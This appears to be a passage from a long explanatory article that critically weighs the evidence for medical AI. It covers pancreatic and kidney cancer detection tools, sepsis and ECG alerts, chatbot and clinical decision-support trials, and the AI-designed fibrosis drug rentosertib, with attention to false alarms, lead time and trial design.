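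When REDMOD flags a scan, the doctor has no specific spot to watch. Goenka lists closer surveillance, molecular imaging and endoscopic ultrasound with tissue sampling as possible next steps, but acknowledges that nobody has defined a procedure for telling true alarms from false ones. In endoscopic ultrasound, a doctor passes a probe through the mouth into the stomach, which lies next to the pancreas, and can push a needle through the stomach wall to take cells. Without a visible mass, it isn't clear where the needle should go, and normal cells from one place do not show that the rest of the pancreas is healthy. Goenka's team is studying whether the signal comes from the part of the pancreas where the tumour later appears.

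Needle sampling can cause bleeding or inflammation of the pancreas. If 1 in 100 patients had a serious complication (an invented figure), sampling every flagged patient would injure about 190 people per 100,000 scanned, whether the scans were of people with new diabetes or of adults in general. Doctors would be looking for 730 cancers among the people with new diabetes and 73 among adults in general.

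Repeating the REDMOD scan may not help much either. The software gave the same result on an earlier scan of the same patient 90% to 92% of the time. Its makers present this consistency as a strength, and it is one for patients with cancer. If the software is as consistent for healthy people, a repeat scan six months later will usually produce the same false alarm.

Surgeons are unlikely to remove a normal-looking pancreas because of a risk score, since the operation is dangerous and removing the whole gland causes lifelong diabetes. A flag would instead lead to more scans until a tumour appears, so the patient would gain less time than REDMOD's lead time. If the software flags a scan 16 months before the usual diagnosis, but the tumour first becomes visible six months before that diagnosis, the patient gains six months at most, and only if scanned at the right time. Whether six months is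 enough depends on how often surgeons can still remove the tumour at that point, which REDMOD's study was not designed to measure.

BMJ Group's announcement cites modelling that projects survival would more than double if the share of cancers found before they spread rose from 10% to 50%. This projection depends on the assumption that cancers a test finds early are no more dangerous than those doctors already find early. That may not have been true of the cancers found by the ovarian blood test.

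### What 100 volunteers can show

Mayo's next study, AI-PACED, follows people forward in time. Its ClinicalTrials.Veeva listing, *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer*, gives a planned enrolment of 100 people aged 50 to 85 at a single site. All must have developed diabetes within the past 180 days and score high on ENDPAC, a formula that picks out the new diabetics most likely to have pancreatic cancer.

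Participants choose their own group. According to the National Cancer Institute's entry for the study, one group has CT scans and gives blood samples at the start, at six months and at twelve months. Another group only gives blood, and researchers only check the medical records of the third. The researchers will follow everyone's records for up to three years.

AI-PACED can show whether people with new diabetes will come back for three scans, how often the software and the radiologists disagree, and what happens to people after a false alarm. The last is valuable because nobody has reported it yet. The study is too small to show that REDMOD finds cancer early, although that is one of its stated aims. At the 1% rate, 100 people would develop one pancreatic cancer in three years. Selecting people by ENDPAC score should raise that, but even five times the rate would mean about five cancers across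 three groups. People who volunteer for repeated scans may also differ from those who don't.

A larger study, the Early Detection Initiative, has 8,869 participants according to its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Detection Initiative for Pancreatic Cancer*. In one group, researchers calculate each participant's ENDPAC score and order abdominal imaging if it is above zero. They only observe the other group. The study does not test REDMOD, but its scans would be well suited to testing it because they come from the people the software is for.

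Proving that screening reduces deaths from pancreatic cancer would take more evidence. If 1% of participants developed the cancer during a randomised trial and four in five of them died of it, the trial would need about 44,000 people with new diabetes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in these deaths. If screening halved the deaths, about 5,800 people per group would be enough. The trial would be fairly quick, since pancreatic cancer usually kills within a few years.

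### PANDA in a Chinese hospital

PANDA (pancreatic cancer detection with artificial intelligence), a tool made by DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, has gone much further into ordinary use. It looks for actual tumours on plain CT scans, which are taken without the injected dye that normally makes tumours stand out. According to Wang's *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a radiologist marked the tumours on dye-enhanced scans of more than 2,000 patients, and engineers transferred the marks to plain scans of the same people so that the software could learn what tumours look like without the dye.

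In the 2023 study that introduced PANDA, the model had a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% on stored scans from more than 20,000 patients. If one in 1,000 people scanned had cancer, those figures would give 93 correct flags and 100 false alarms per 100,000 scans, so nearly half the flags would be right.

The Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University began using PANDA in November 2024 on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. By Wang's account, written about a year later, it had read more than 180,000 scans and issued about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided about 300 of those needed follow-up and found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them early. So fewer than 2% of the alerts, and about 8% of the cases doctors followed up, were cancer. At 99.9% specificity, PANDA should have raised about 180 false alarms, but it raised more than seven times as many. Some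 of the alerts were for pancreatitis, a real illness, but the gap between the published test and the hospital's results is still large.

Goenka told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have gone through the fear of cancer and needless tests. The worry is reasonable, though REDMOD's own false alarm rate is about 25 times as high as PANDA's was in Ningbo. The hospital's doctors checked the alerts before calling anyone in, so about 1,100 people did not get a call. The hospital did not have enough staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up.

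The reported number of cancers has since jumped. Caixin Global's *AI Boosts Early Detection Rate for a Particularly Deadly Cancer* (2025) reported seven early cases among more than 30,000 people by March 2025. In September 2026 a Hangzhou newspaper, based on an interview with Ling Zhang (张灵), one of PANDA's creators, reported 84 cancers in more than 240,000 scans by early August. Of these, 43 were early, and 38 patients had surgery intended to cure them. With Wang's figures, that would mean about 60 cancers in the latest 60,000 scans, after two dozen in the first 180,000. The software probably did not get seven or eight times better at finding cancer in a few months, so Wang and the newspaper may be counting different things. Even the higher total is only one cancer per 2,900 scans, which makes the assumption of one in 1,000 look generous.

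These counts exclude patients who fell ill after PANDA cleared them, so its sensitivity in Ningbo is unknown. They also don't show how many of the cancers the hospital would have found anyway. Wang reports that the patients with the most common and deadliest type had all come in with symptoms such as bloating or nausea. In such patients PANDA serves more to catch missed diagnoses than to screen, and that may be its best use. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, thought well-trained radiologists should have seen some of the tumours in the 2023 study without help, but that the software could be valuable where specialists are scarce.

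Zhu Kelei, who heads the hospital's pancreatic department, told Wang that AI had certainly saved these patients' lives. It may have saved some, but the patient in Wang's story had a neuroendocrine tumour, a rarer and less aggressive type that a test would find disproportionately often because of length bias.

The article based on the interview with Zhang also reports a clinical trial in Shanghai, where 90% of patients in the screened group were alive a year after diagnosis, compared with 49% in the control group. Pancreatic cancer kills so quickly that a lead time of six months is enough to let many more patients survive a year after diagnosis without postponing any deaths. The trial's organisers could settle whether screening postponed deaths by publishing the number of pancreatic cancer deaths among everyone enrolled in each group.

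Zhang's other survival figure is harder to dismiss. *Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, a review, gives a median survival of 9.8 years for people at high risk whose cancer was found under surveillance and 1.5 years for other patients. A lead time of two or three years cannot explain the whole eight-year gap. Slow-growing tumours and the better health of people who attend regular check-ups could explain part of it, but successful surgery probably explains some too. The patients under surveillance had regular examinations because of their known risk, not a plain CT scan for an unrelated complaint.

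The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* found no study showing that AI imaging had improved the stage at diagnosis, the share of patients who could have surgery, or survival. A trial of PANDA Pro, an upgraded version of PANDA, is running at a hospital in Zhejiang until August 2027. Its primary endpoint, according to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah, is doctors' detection of pancreatic lesions, so the trial will not show whether AI improves those outcomes.

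### Thirteen kidney cancers out of thirteen

On 4 December 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge published results in *Nature Health* for a kidney cancer tool called RADAR (RAdiological Domain-Adaptive Recognition). They trained it on more than 1,300 pairs of CT scans to recognise kidney tumours on the low-dose plain scans used in lung screening. Faisal (2026), in *Cambridge AI Detects All 13 Kidney Cancers*, reports that it flagged all 13 confirmed cancers among 3,999 people.

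The scans came from the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial, which offered an abdominal scan to smokers and former smokers aged 55 to 80 who were already having their lungs scanned. This makes RADAR's test much more realistic than REDMOD's, because the participants were the people on whom a health service would use the tool, and kidney cancer occurred among them at its natural rate of about one in 300.

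A trial with a realistic base rate includes few cancers, and a perfect score on 13 cases does not mean that a tool catches every cancer. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90%, meaning it misses one cancer in ten, would still catch all 13 in about 25% of such trials (0.9 multiplied by itself 13 times). At a true sensitivity of 80% the chance is 5.5%, and at 75% it is 2.4%. A 95% confidence interval usually stops where the result would have a chance of 2.5%, so the interval here runs from about 75% to 100%.

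By the same arithmetic, RADAR would have to catch 72 cancers in a row to rule out a sensitivity below 95%, which would mean scanning about 22,000 people at Yorkshire's rate. REDMOD's result of 46 out of 63 has a similar margin of error, with a range of about 60% to 83%.

RADAR's total of thirteen cancers also includes only known cases. Stewart, Godoy and colleagues (2024), in *Abdominal noncontrast Computed Tomography scanning to screen for kidney cancer*, found a suspicious kidney lesion in 25 of the 4,019 people they scanned. After six months, laboratory tests had confirmed cancer in ten. The other three were presumably confirmed later. A cancer that both the trial's radiologists and RADAR missed would not appear in the total, so it could not lower the tool's measured sensitivity. The radiologists did overlook a mass 2.3 centimetres across that RADAR flagged. Checking national cancer records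 for everyone in the trial over the next few years would reveal the tumours that both missed.

RADAR also missed four of eight lesions that doctors wanted to investigate further, all of them 18 millimetres or smaller. If all eight proved to be cancer, its sensitivity would fall to 17 of 21, or 81%. Small lesions matter most for a test meant to find cancer early, though some of these may be harmless.

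RADAR's specificity was 93.4%, which means about 260 false alarms among 4,000 people. Only about one flag in 20 was a confirmed cancer. The radiologists had flagged 25 people. RADAR might still save work if a radiologist had to look only at the kidneys it flagged. But the Yorkshire scans also revealed 60 dangerous bulges in the main artery of the abdomen and ten cancers outside the kidney, which a program that reads only kidneys would not detect.

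Overdiagnosis is a known problem with kidney tumours. Over the years, scans for other complaints have found many more of them without a matching fall in deaths, and up to a fifth of the masses that surgeons remove are benign. RADAR flagged all five benign tumours in the trial. Faisal reports simulations in which AI cuts the cost of kidney screening by 44% and its radiation by 29%, but no trial has yet shown that kidney screening prevents deaths.

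Scanning the whole abdomen also turns up many findings besides cancer. Stewart and colleagues sent 611 people, or 15% of those scanned, for further tests or a clinic visit, and 25 people had treatment intended to cure. Software that checks for many conditions at once could send even more people for follow-up. In September 2026, DAMO Academy published a model, also named RADAR, that checks dye-enhanced abdominal scans for 146 conditions. If each check had a specificity of 99% and the errors were independent, 77% of healthy people would have at least one false alarm. Zhang says the model is not suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms, because it needs the dye.

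## Hospital alerts and chatbots: AI diagnosis of people already ill

People who are already ill are easier to study than people in screening programmes. The base rate is higher, because a hospital patient with a fever is far more likely to have a dangerous infection than a healthy adult is to have a hidden cancer. Lead time is usually hours or days, so it distorts survival figures less. Results also come sooner. UKCTOCS, the British ovarian cancer screening trial, needed 200,000 women and almost 20 years, but a hospital trial can measure deaths after one or three months.

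Some of the problems with evaluating screening also apply to diagnosing people who are already ill. If an alert led doctors to diagnose sepsis in patients with milder infections, the survival rate of sepsis patients would rise even if the alert saved no one, so trials still have to count deaths among everyone enrolled. Unlike most people being screened, these patients already have a doctor looking after them. An alert helps only if it comes before the doctor has noticed the problem and the doctor then does something different. These conditions correspond to the third and fourth levels of Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy, which accuracy figures do not measure.

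### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment seems to matter, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay to a 4% increase in deaths.

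In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals and health systems use, released a program that calculated every patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals turned it on. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers got 0.63 when they checked the program against about 38,500 stays at their own hospital. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients, so an alert raised the likelihood of sepsis by only about five percentage points.

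Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. The company used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program also used antibiotics as an input, so it could appear accurate by detecting treatment that a doctor had just begun, which would not help that doctor. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition that meant little to patients.

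The Michigan data also show that the alert could rarely have changed anything. Of the 6,971 stays it flagged, only 183, or one in 38, involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. At other hospitals, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### The rebuilt version

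Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis: suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the cut-off in each system so that the program caught 60% of sepsis cases.

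| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median head start on clinicians | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and it still did better when Wong and colleagues counted only warnings that came before clinicians suspected sepsis. But at least 74% of its flags were false. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but the positive predictive value was higher because the program wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 17% at Michigan. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could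 miss most of its cases or get far too many alerts.

The 60% figure is a little too high. The program gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that gap. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the program caught about 42% of all cases there. The alerts were also live during the study. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the patient more likely to be counted. Sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

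Wong and colleagues did not study deaths, but a rough calculation can estimate how many the alerts might prevent. Suppose 10 of every 100 sepsis patients die, which is close to the rate at these hospitals. The program flags 60 of the 100 and, with a positive predictive value of 20%, also flags 240 patients without sepsis. If each correct alert brings treatment forward by three hours, and each hour cuts deaths by 4%, the alerts prevent about 0.7 of the 6 deaths expected among the 60. Staff would have to check more than 400 flagged patients to prevent one death. That could well be worthwhile, since a nurse can do a first check quickly, but the benefit depends on doctors acting at once and on earlier treatment being the cause of the 4% reduction.

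By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. If the organisations still using the first version switched in random order and compared deaths among all their patients, they could find out cheaply whether the better alert saves lives.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes an alert that automatically calls a hospital's rapid response team rather than relying on a busy doctor to respond. The team treats patients who suddenly get worse. The alert was associated with more calls to the team and fewer deaths, but other changes in care may also have contributed.

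### A heart-tracing alert that reduced deaths

The best evidence that an AI alert can save hospital patients comes from a Taiwanese trial that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. Its primary endpoint was death from any cause within 90 days. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, counted 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI, none of which had deaths as its primary endpoint.

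The software reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The trial randomised 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals. For patients in the alert group, the doctor received the AI's report, plus a warning if the risk score was above a fixed cut-off. About 10% of patients scored above it. For patients in the control group, the doctor received neither.

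Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a relative reduction of 17%. That is roughly 290 deaths compared with 340, or one fewer for every 140 patients. The uncertainty range for the reduction is 1% to 30%, so a few more deaths in the alert group would have made the result statistically non-significant. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, deaths were 31% lower in the alert group (range 10% to 47%), and these patients received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. The planners had specified this subgroup in advance, and an effect should appear there if the warnings were responsible.

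One secondary result looks too good. In the high-risk subgroup, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease compared with 2.4% of the control group, a fall of 93%. With about 800 such patients in each group, that means around 2 deaths against 19, and numbers this small can greatly exaggerate an effect. The difference of about 17 deaths is also only about a third of the overall difference in deaths, so if the whole difference is real, most of it came from other causes. This is plausible, because control patients with high-risk ECGs were also more likely to die of sepsis and cancer, so the software seems to pick out very ill patients in general.

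Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, suggested in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the benefit may have come from the extra time clinicians spent with some patients rather than from the AI's predictions. A trial could test this by adding a third group, whose doctors receive warnings from a simple score of pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs. If those warnings worked as well, hospitals could get the same benefit without the AI.

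Another weakness of the trial, which is harder to fix, is that the same doctors treated both groups, and intensive care is limited. If warnings drew beds and attention away from control patients, the gap between the groups would be larger than the benefit of using the alerts for every patient. Thirteen of the researchers may earn money if the algorithm is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

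The result therefore needs repeating, but no one appears to have published a second trial with deaths as the primary endpoint. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. The closest follow-up, from the same Taiwanese group, is *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It randomised 13,631 inpatients and tested a different program that looks for hearts that pump weakly. Doctors who received its warnings diagnosed a weak heart in 1.5% of patients, compared with 1.1% in the control group, without ordering more heart scans. Deaths within 30 days were about the same, at 4.3% with the warnings and 4.5% without, and the adjusted comparison showed no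 difference. This is not a failed replication, because the program had another purpose and drugs for a weak heart may need longer than 30 days to show an effect.

### Chatbots with and without people

Hospital alerts use measurements that staff have already taken, but a chatbot depends on what a person types. A trial led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi at Oxford shows how much this matters.

Doctors wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. The researchers first gave the full text to three chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then randomised almost 1,300 online volunteers to use either one of the chatbots or their usual method, which for most was a search engine, to name the likely condition in a scenario and choose what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. The figures come from Science News' *Real-world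 medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

| | Named the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 95% | over 56% |
| Volunteers using a chatbot | under 35% | about 44% |

Volunteers without a chatbot named the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than those who used one. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the chatbots also did not help people make better decisions.

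The chatbots had the medical knowledge, so accuracy was lost in their conversations with volunteers. Volunteers gave information a little at a time and did not know which details mattered. The chatbots mixed good and bad suggestions, and volunteers sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two volunteers described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One reported suddenly having the worst headache ever, and the chatbot advised getting medical help immediately. The other called it a terrible headache, and the chatbot suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal.

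The 95% figure overstates how well the chatbots would do in real use, much as testing on known patients overstates the accuracy of a screening test, because a scenario written by a doctor contains the relevant facts and leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. The volunteers' results are closer to real use, but the volunteers were healthy people acting a part. Someone who really has the headache might describe it better than they did, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

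The chatbots tested date from late 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A chatbot that asked the right follow-up questions could close much of the gap, and Mahdi's team plans further studies over time. Repeating the trial with each new generation of chatbots would show whether the gap had closed, and a trial with 1,300 online volunteers is cheap. Higher scores on written cases would not show this, because the chatbots' 95% was already close to perfect.

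Using a chatbot does not automatically help doctors either. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through standard cases. The median score was 76% for those with a chatbot and 74% for those without.

### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried to solve the conversation problem with AI Consult, a tool that works from written notes instead of a conversation. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. Each time an officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and the officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

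Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

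The reported figures imply that the reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, although only about one patient in 23 was not feeling better. Most of these errors evidently made no difference to how patients felt soon afterwards. Some may have been gaps in the record, since the reviewers judged what officers had written, and the tool prompted officers to write more, for instance by showing a red warning when a pulse or temperature was missing.

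A later randomised trial at Penda's clinics used patients' health as its primary endpoint. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). An expert panel decided which patients' treatment had failed.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
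| Died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Feverish patients given the right antibiotic treatment | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The first row slightly favors the control group, but the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups, and one supplied 585 control patients and only 90 AI patients. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues translate this into about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is therefore quite possible, but a large one is unlikely.

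Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher. The prescriptions and diagnoses in the table did not improve in the same way, which strengthens the suspicion that the tool improved records more than care. However, some of those comparisons involve few patients, and spending on antibiotics fell slightly.

Officers also ignored much of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. In the panel's view, 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A better model would not help much if officers kept treating its advice this way.

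The trial was also limited by having few bad outcomes, a problem most hospital trials don't have. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the doctor does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

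Two weeks is also too short to reveal some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If she had sent the child home, the harm might have appeared months later, after a 14-day trial had recorded the visit as successful. One case cannot show how often the tool helps in this way, or how often it distracts an officer from something else.

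AI Consult cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient. At that price, Penda has a reasonable case for keeping a tool that seems safe and may help a little. The evidence does not show that it makes patients healthier.

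## AI-designed drugs

A cancer test, a hospital alert or a chatbot can help patients only by leading them to a treatment that works, whereas a claim about a new drug is about the treatment itself. The question is whether patients who take the drug do better than similar patients who don't. Drug companies have used randomised trials to answer it for decades, and most drugs that enter those trials fail. Companies now announce that AI designs drugs in months instead of years, but this saves time before the first patient takes the drug, and most of the failures happen after that.

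### From target to phase 3

Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, called the target, and changing what it does. Researchers choose a target they think drives the disease, find a molecule that binds to it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. They then test it in people in three phases of trials.

| Step | What AI contributes | What success can show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Ranks proteins using gene data and published research | The protein is linked to the disease |
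| Designing a molecule | Proposes molecules and predicts which will bind | The molecule binds to the target |
| Cells and animals | Predicts which molecules will be toxic or break down too fast | The molecule works in a model of the disease |
| Phase 1, dozens of people, usually healthy | Little | Which doses people tolerate |
| Phase 2, dozens to hundreds of patients | Can pick patients likely to get worse soon | A short-term effect on some measurement, and common side effects |
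| Phase 3, hundreds to thousands of patients | Can pick patients, as in phase 2 | Whether patients do better over months or years |

A drug's binding to its target is like a screening test's accuracy, because researchers measure it under conditions they choose and it doesn't yet show what happens to patients. A change in a blood protein, or in lung function over a few weeks, is like stage shift, because researchers would see it if the drug worked but can also see it when the drug doesn't. A phase 3 trial that measures how patients feel or how long they live is like a screening trial that counts deaths.

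AI contributes indirectly to the later trials. A trial can show that a drug slows a disease only if the disease gets worse in the patients who don't take it. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Spagnolo and Maher, 2024) describes software that reads lung scans to identify patients whose breathing is likely to decline quickly. Enrolling those patients could make a trial smaller, but the trial would still have to run long enough for the decline to happen.

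### One protein design in nine

The newest example of the design step comes from OpenAI, which reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. This work usually needs specialised biology software, and specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that in laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to all five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, put the share of designs that bound at about 11%.

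That 11% is in effect a positive predictive value. It would be poor for a cancer test, but it is useful here because a wrong proposal wastes only a laboratory test. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that makes 40 of them has a 99% chance of getting at least one that binds.

A protein that binds its target may still be useless as a drug. It may attach to a part of the target that doesn't matter, fail to reach the diseased organ or provoke the immune system. The target may also have little to do with the disease.

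### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, which uses generative AI to look for drugs, has taken one candidate, rentosertib, through most of the steps in the table. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. About 5 million people have IPF, and half of them die within three or four years of diagnosis. Two older drugs, pirfenidone and nintedanib, slow the loss of lung function but don't stop it.

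Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. One program searched gene data, papers and grant applications for proteins linked to fibrosis and ageing, and ranked the enzyme TNIK first. Cancer researchers already knew TNIK, but nobody had tested a drug against it in people with fibrosis. Other software then generated molecules to fit the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, these had to form a bond at a particular point in TNIK's working pocket and have a water-repelling part to fill the space behind it.

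In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren and colleagues (2024) reported that going from target to candidate drug took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the usual time for this work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the industry's figures for speed and cost come from the industry itself. The TNIK inhibitor reduced fibrosis in animals, and 78 healthy people took part in a phase 1 trial without serious problems.

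The phase 2a trial, GENESIS-IPF, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. It randomised 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals to one of four groups for 12 weeks. Eighteen took 30 milligrams once a day, 18 took 30 milligrams twice a day, 18 took 60 milligrams once a day and 17 took a placebo. About half were also taking one of the older drugs.

The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients with at least one side effect during treatment. That share was similar in all four groups, so Insilico Medicine (2025) announced that the trial had met its endpoint. The most common problems linked to the drug were diarrhoea and abnormal liver tests, each in 14.8% of patients, which would be 8 of the 54 who took it. Groups this small are likely to reveal only frequent problems. If a serious reaction affects one patient in 50, a group of 18 has about a 70% chance of containing no case.

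The researchers measured lung function, a secondary endpoint, as forced vital capacity (FVC), the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, FVC had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 milligrams a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The increase is striking because existing drugs for the disease only slow the loss of lung function.

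However, two good attempts by the same person a few minutes apart can differ by 150 millilitres, and each average came from fewer than 20 people. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's researchers give ranges of 10.9 to 185.9 for the high-dose group and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. A rough calculation from those ranges gives a gap between the groups of 119 millilitres, with an interval from just below zero to about 240, so the data are consistent with a very large benefit or with none. The April 2026 review that cautioned about the industry's figures wrongly reports the 98.4 millilitres as a statistically significant gain over placebo, when it is the high-dose patients' average change from their own starting point.

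The placebo figure also changed between Insilico's first announcement and the journal paper. In November 2024, Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reported the announcement, which gave a fall of 62.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The journal gave a fall of 20.3 millilitres and the same high-dose figure as before, so the gap between drug and placebo shrank by a quarter without any new patients. In a group of 17 people, a total difference of about 700 millilitres would shift the average that far, so one patient's reading could account for it. Two patients in the trial, one of them on placebo, had readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 millilitres.

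Two other results favour the drug. Patients on the highest dose scored two points better than the placebo group on a cough questionnaire, though the two lower doses made no meaningful difference. Their blood levels of a protein involved in making scar tissue also fell, most of all in those whose lung function improved, which supports the idea that the drug acts on fibrosis. But the blood analysis was exploratory, and when many proteins are measured in a few dozen patients, some will correlate with lung function by chance.

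### Four drugs that looked just as good

Other IPF drugs have had phase 2 results as good as rentosertib's. The table gives the average change in FVC on the drug, then on placebo. Some early trials reported the change in percentage points of the FVC expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

| Drug | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 12 weeks, +25 ml and −70 ml | Stopped early, no benefit |
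| Pamrevlumab | 48 weeks, −2.9 and −7.2 points | 48 weeks, −260 ml and −330 ml, not significant |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | 28 weeks, −2.5 and −4.8 points | 52 weeks, −236 ml and −215 ml, stopped early |
| Nerandomilast | 12 weeks, +6 ml and −82 ml | 52 weeks, −115 ml and −184 ml, significant |
| Rentosertib | 12 weeks, +98 ml and −20 ml | Under way |

The nerandomilast figures come from the trial reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The phase 2 figures are medians for patients taking no other IPF drug, and the phase 3 figures are for the higher dose.

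Ziritaxestat is the closest match to rentosertib. Its phase 2a trial also lasted 12 weeks and had only 23 patients, and lung function rose on the drug and fell on placebo. According to *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*, the two phase 3 trials that followed found that the drug did not meaningfully slow the decline in lung function. The organisers stopped the trials after enrolling 1,306 patients, partly because more patients were dying on the drug. Spagnolo and Maher explain that ziritaxestat and nintedanib interfered with each other in the body, which researchers discovered only after the phase 3 trials had begun.

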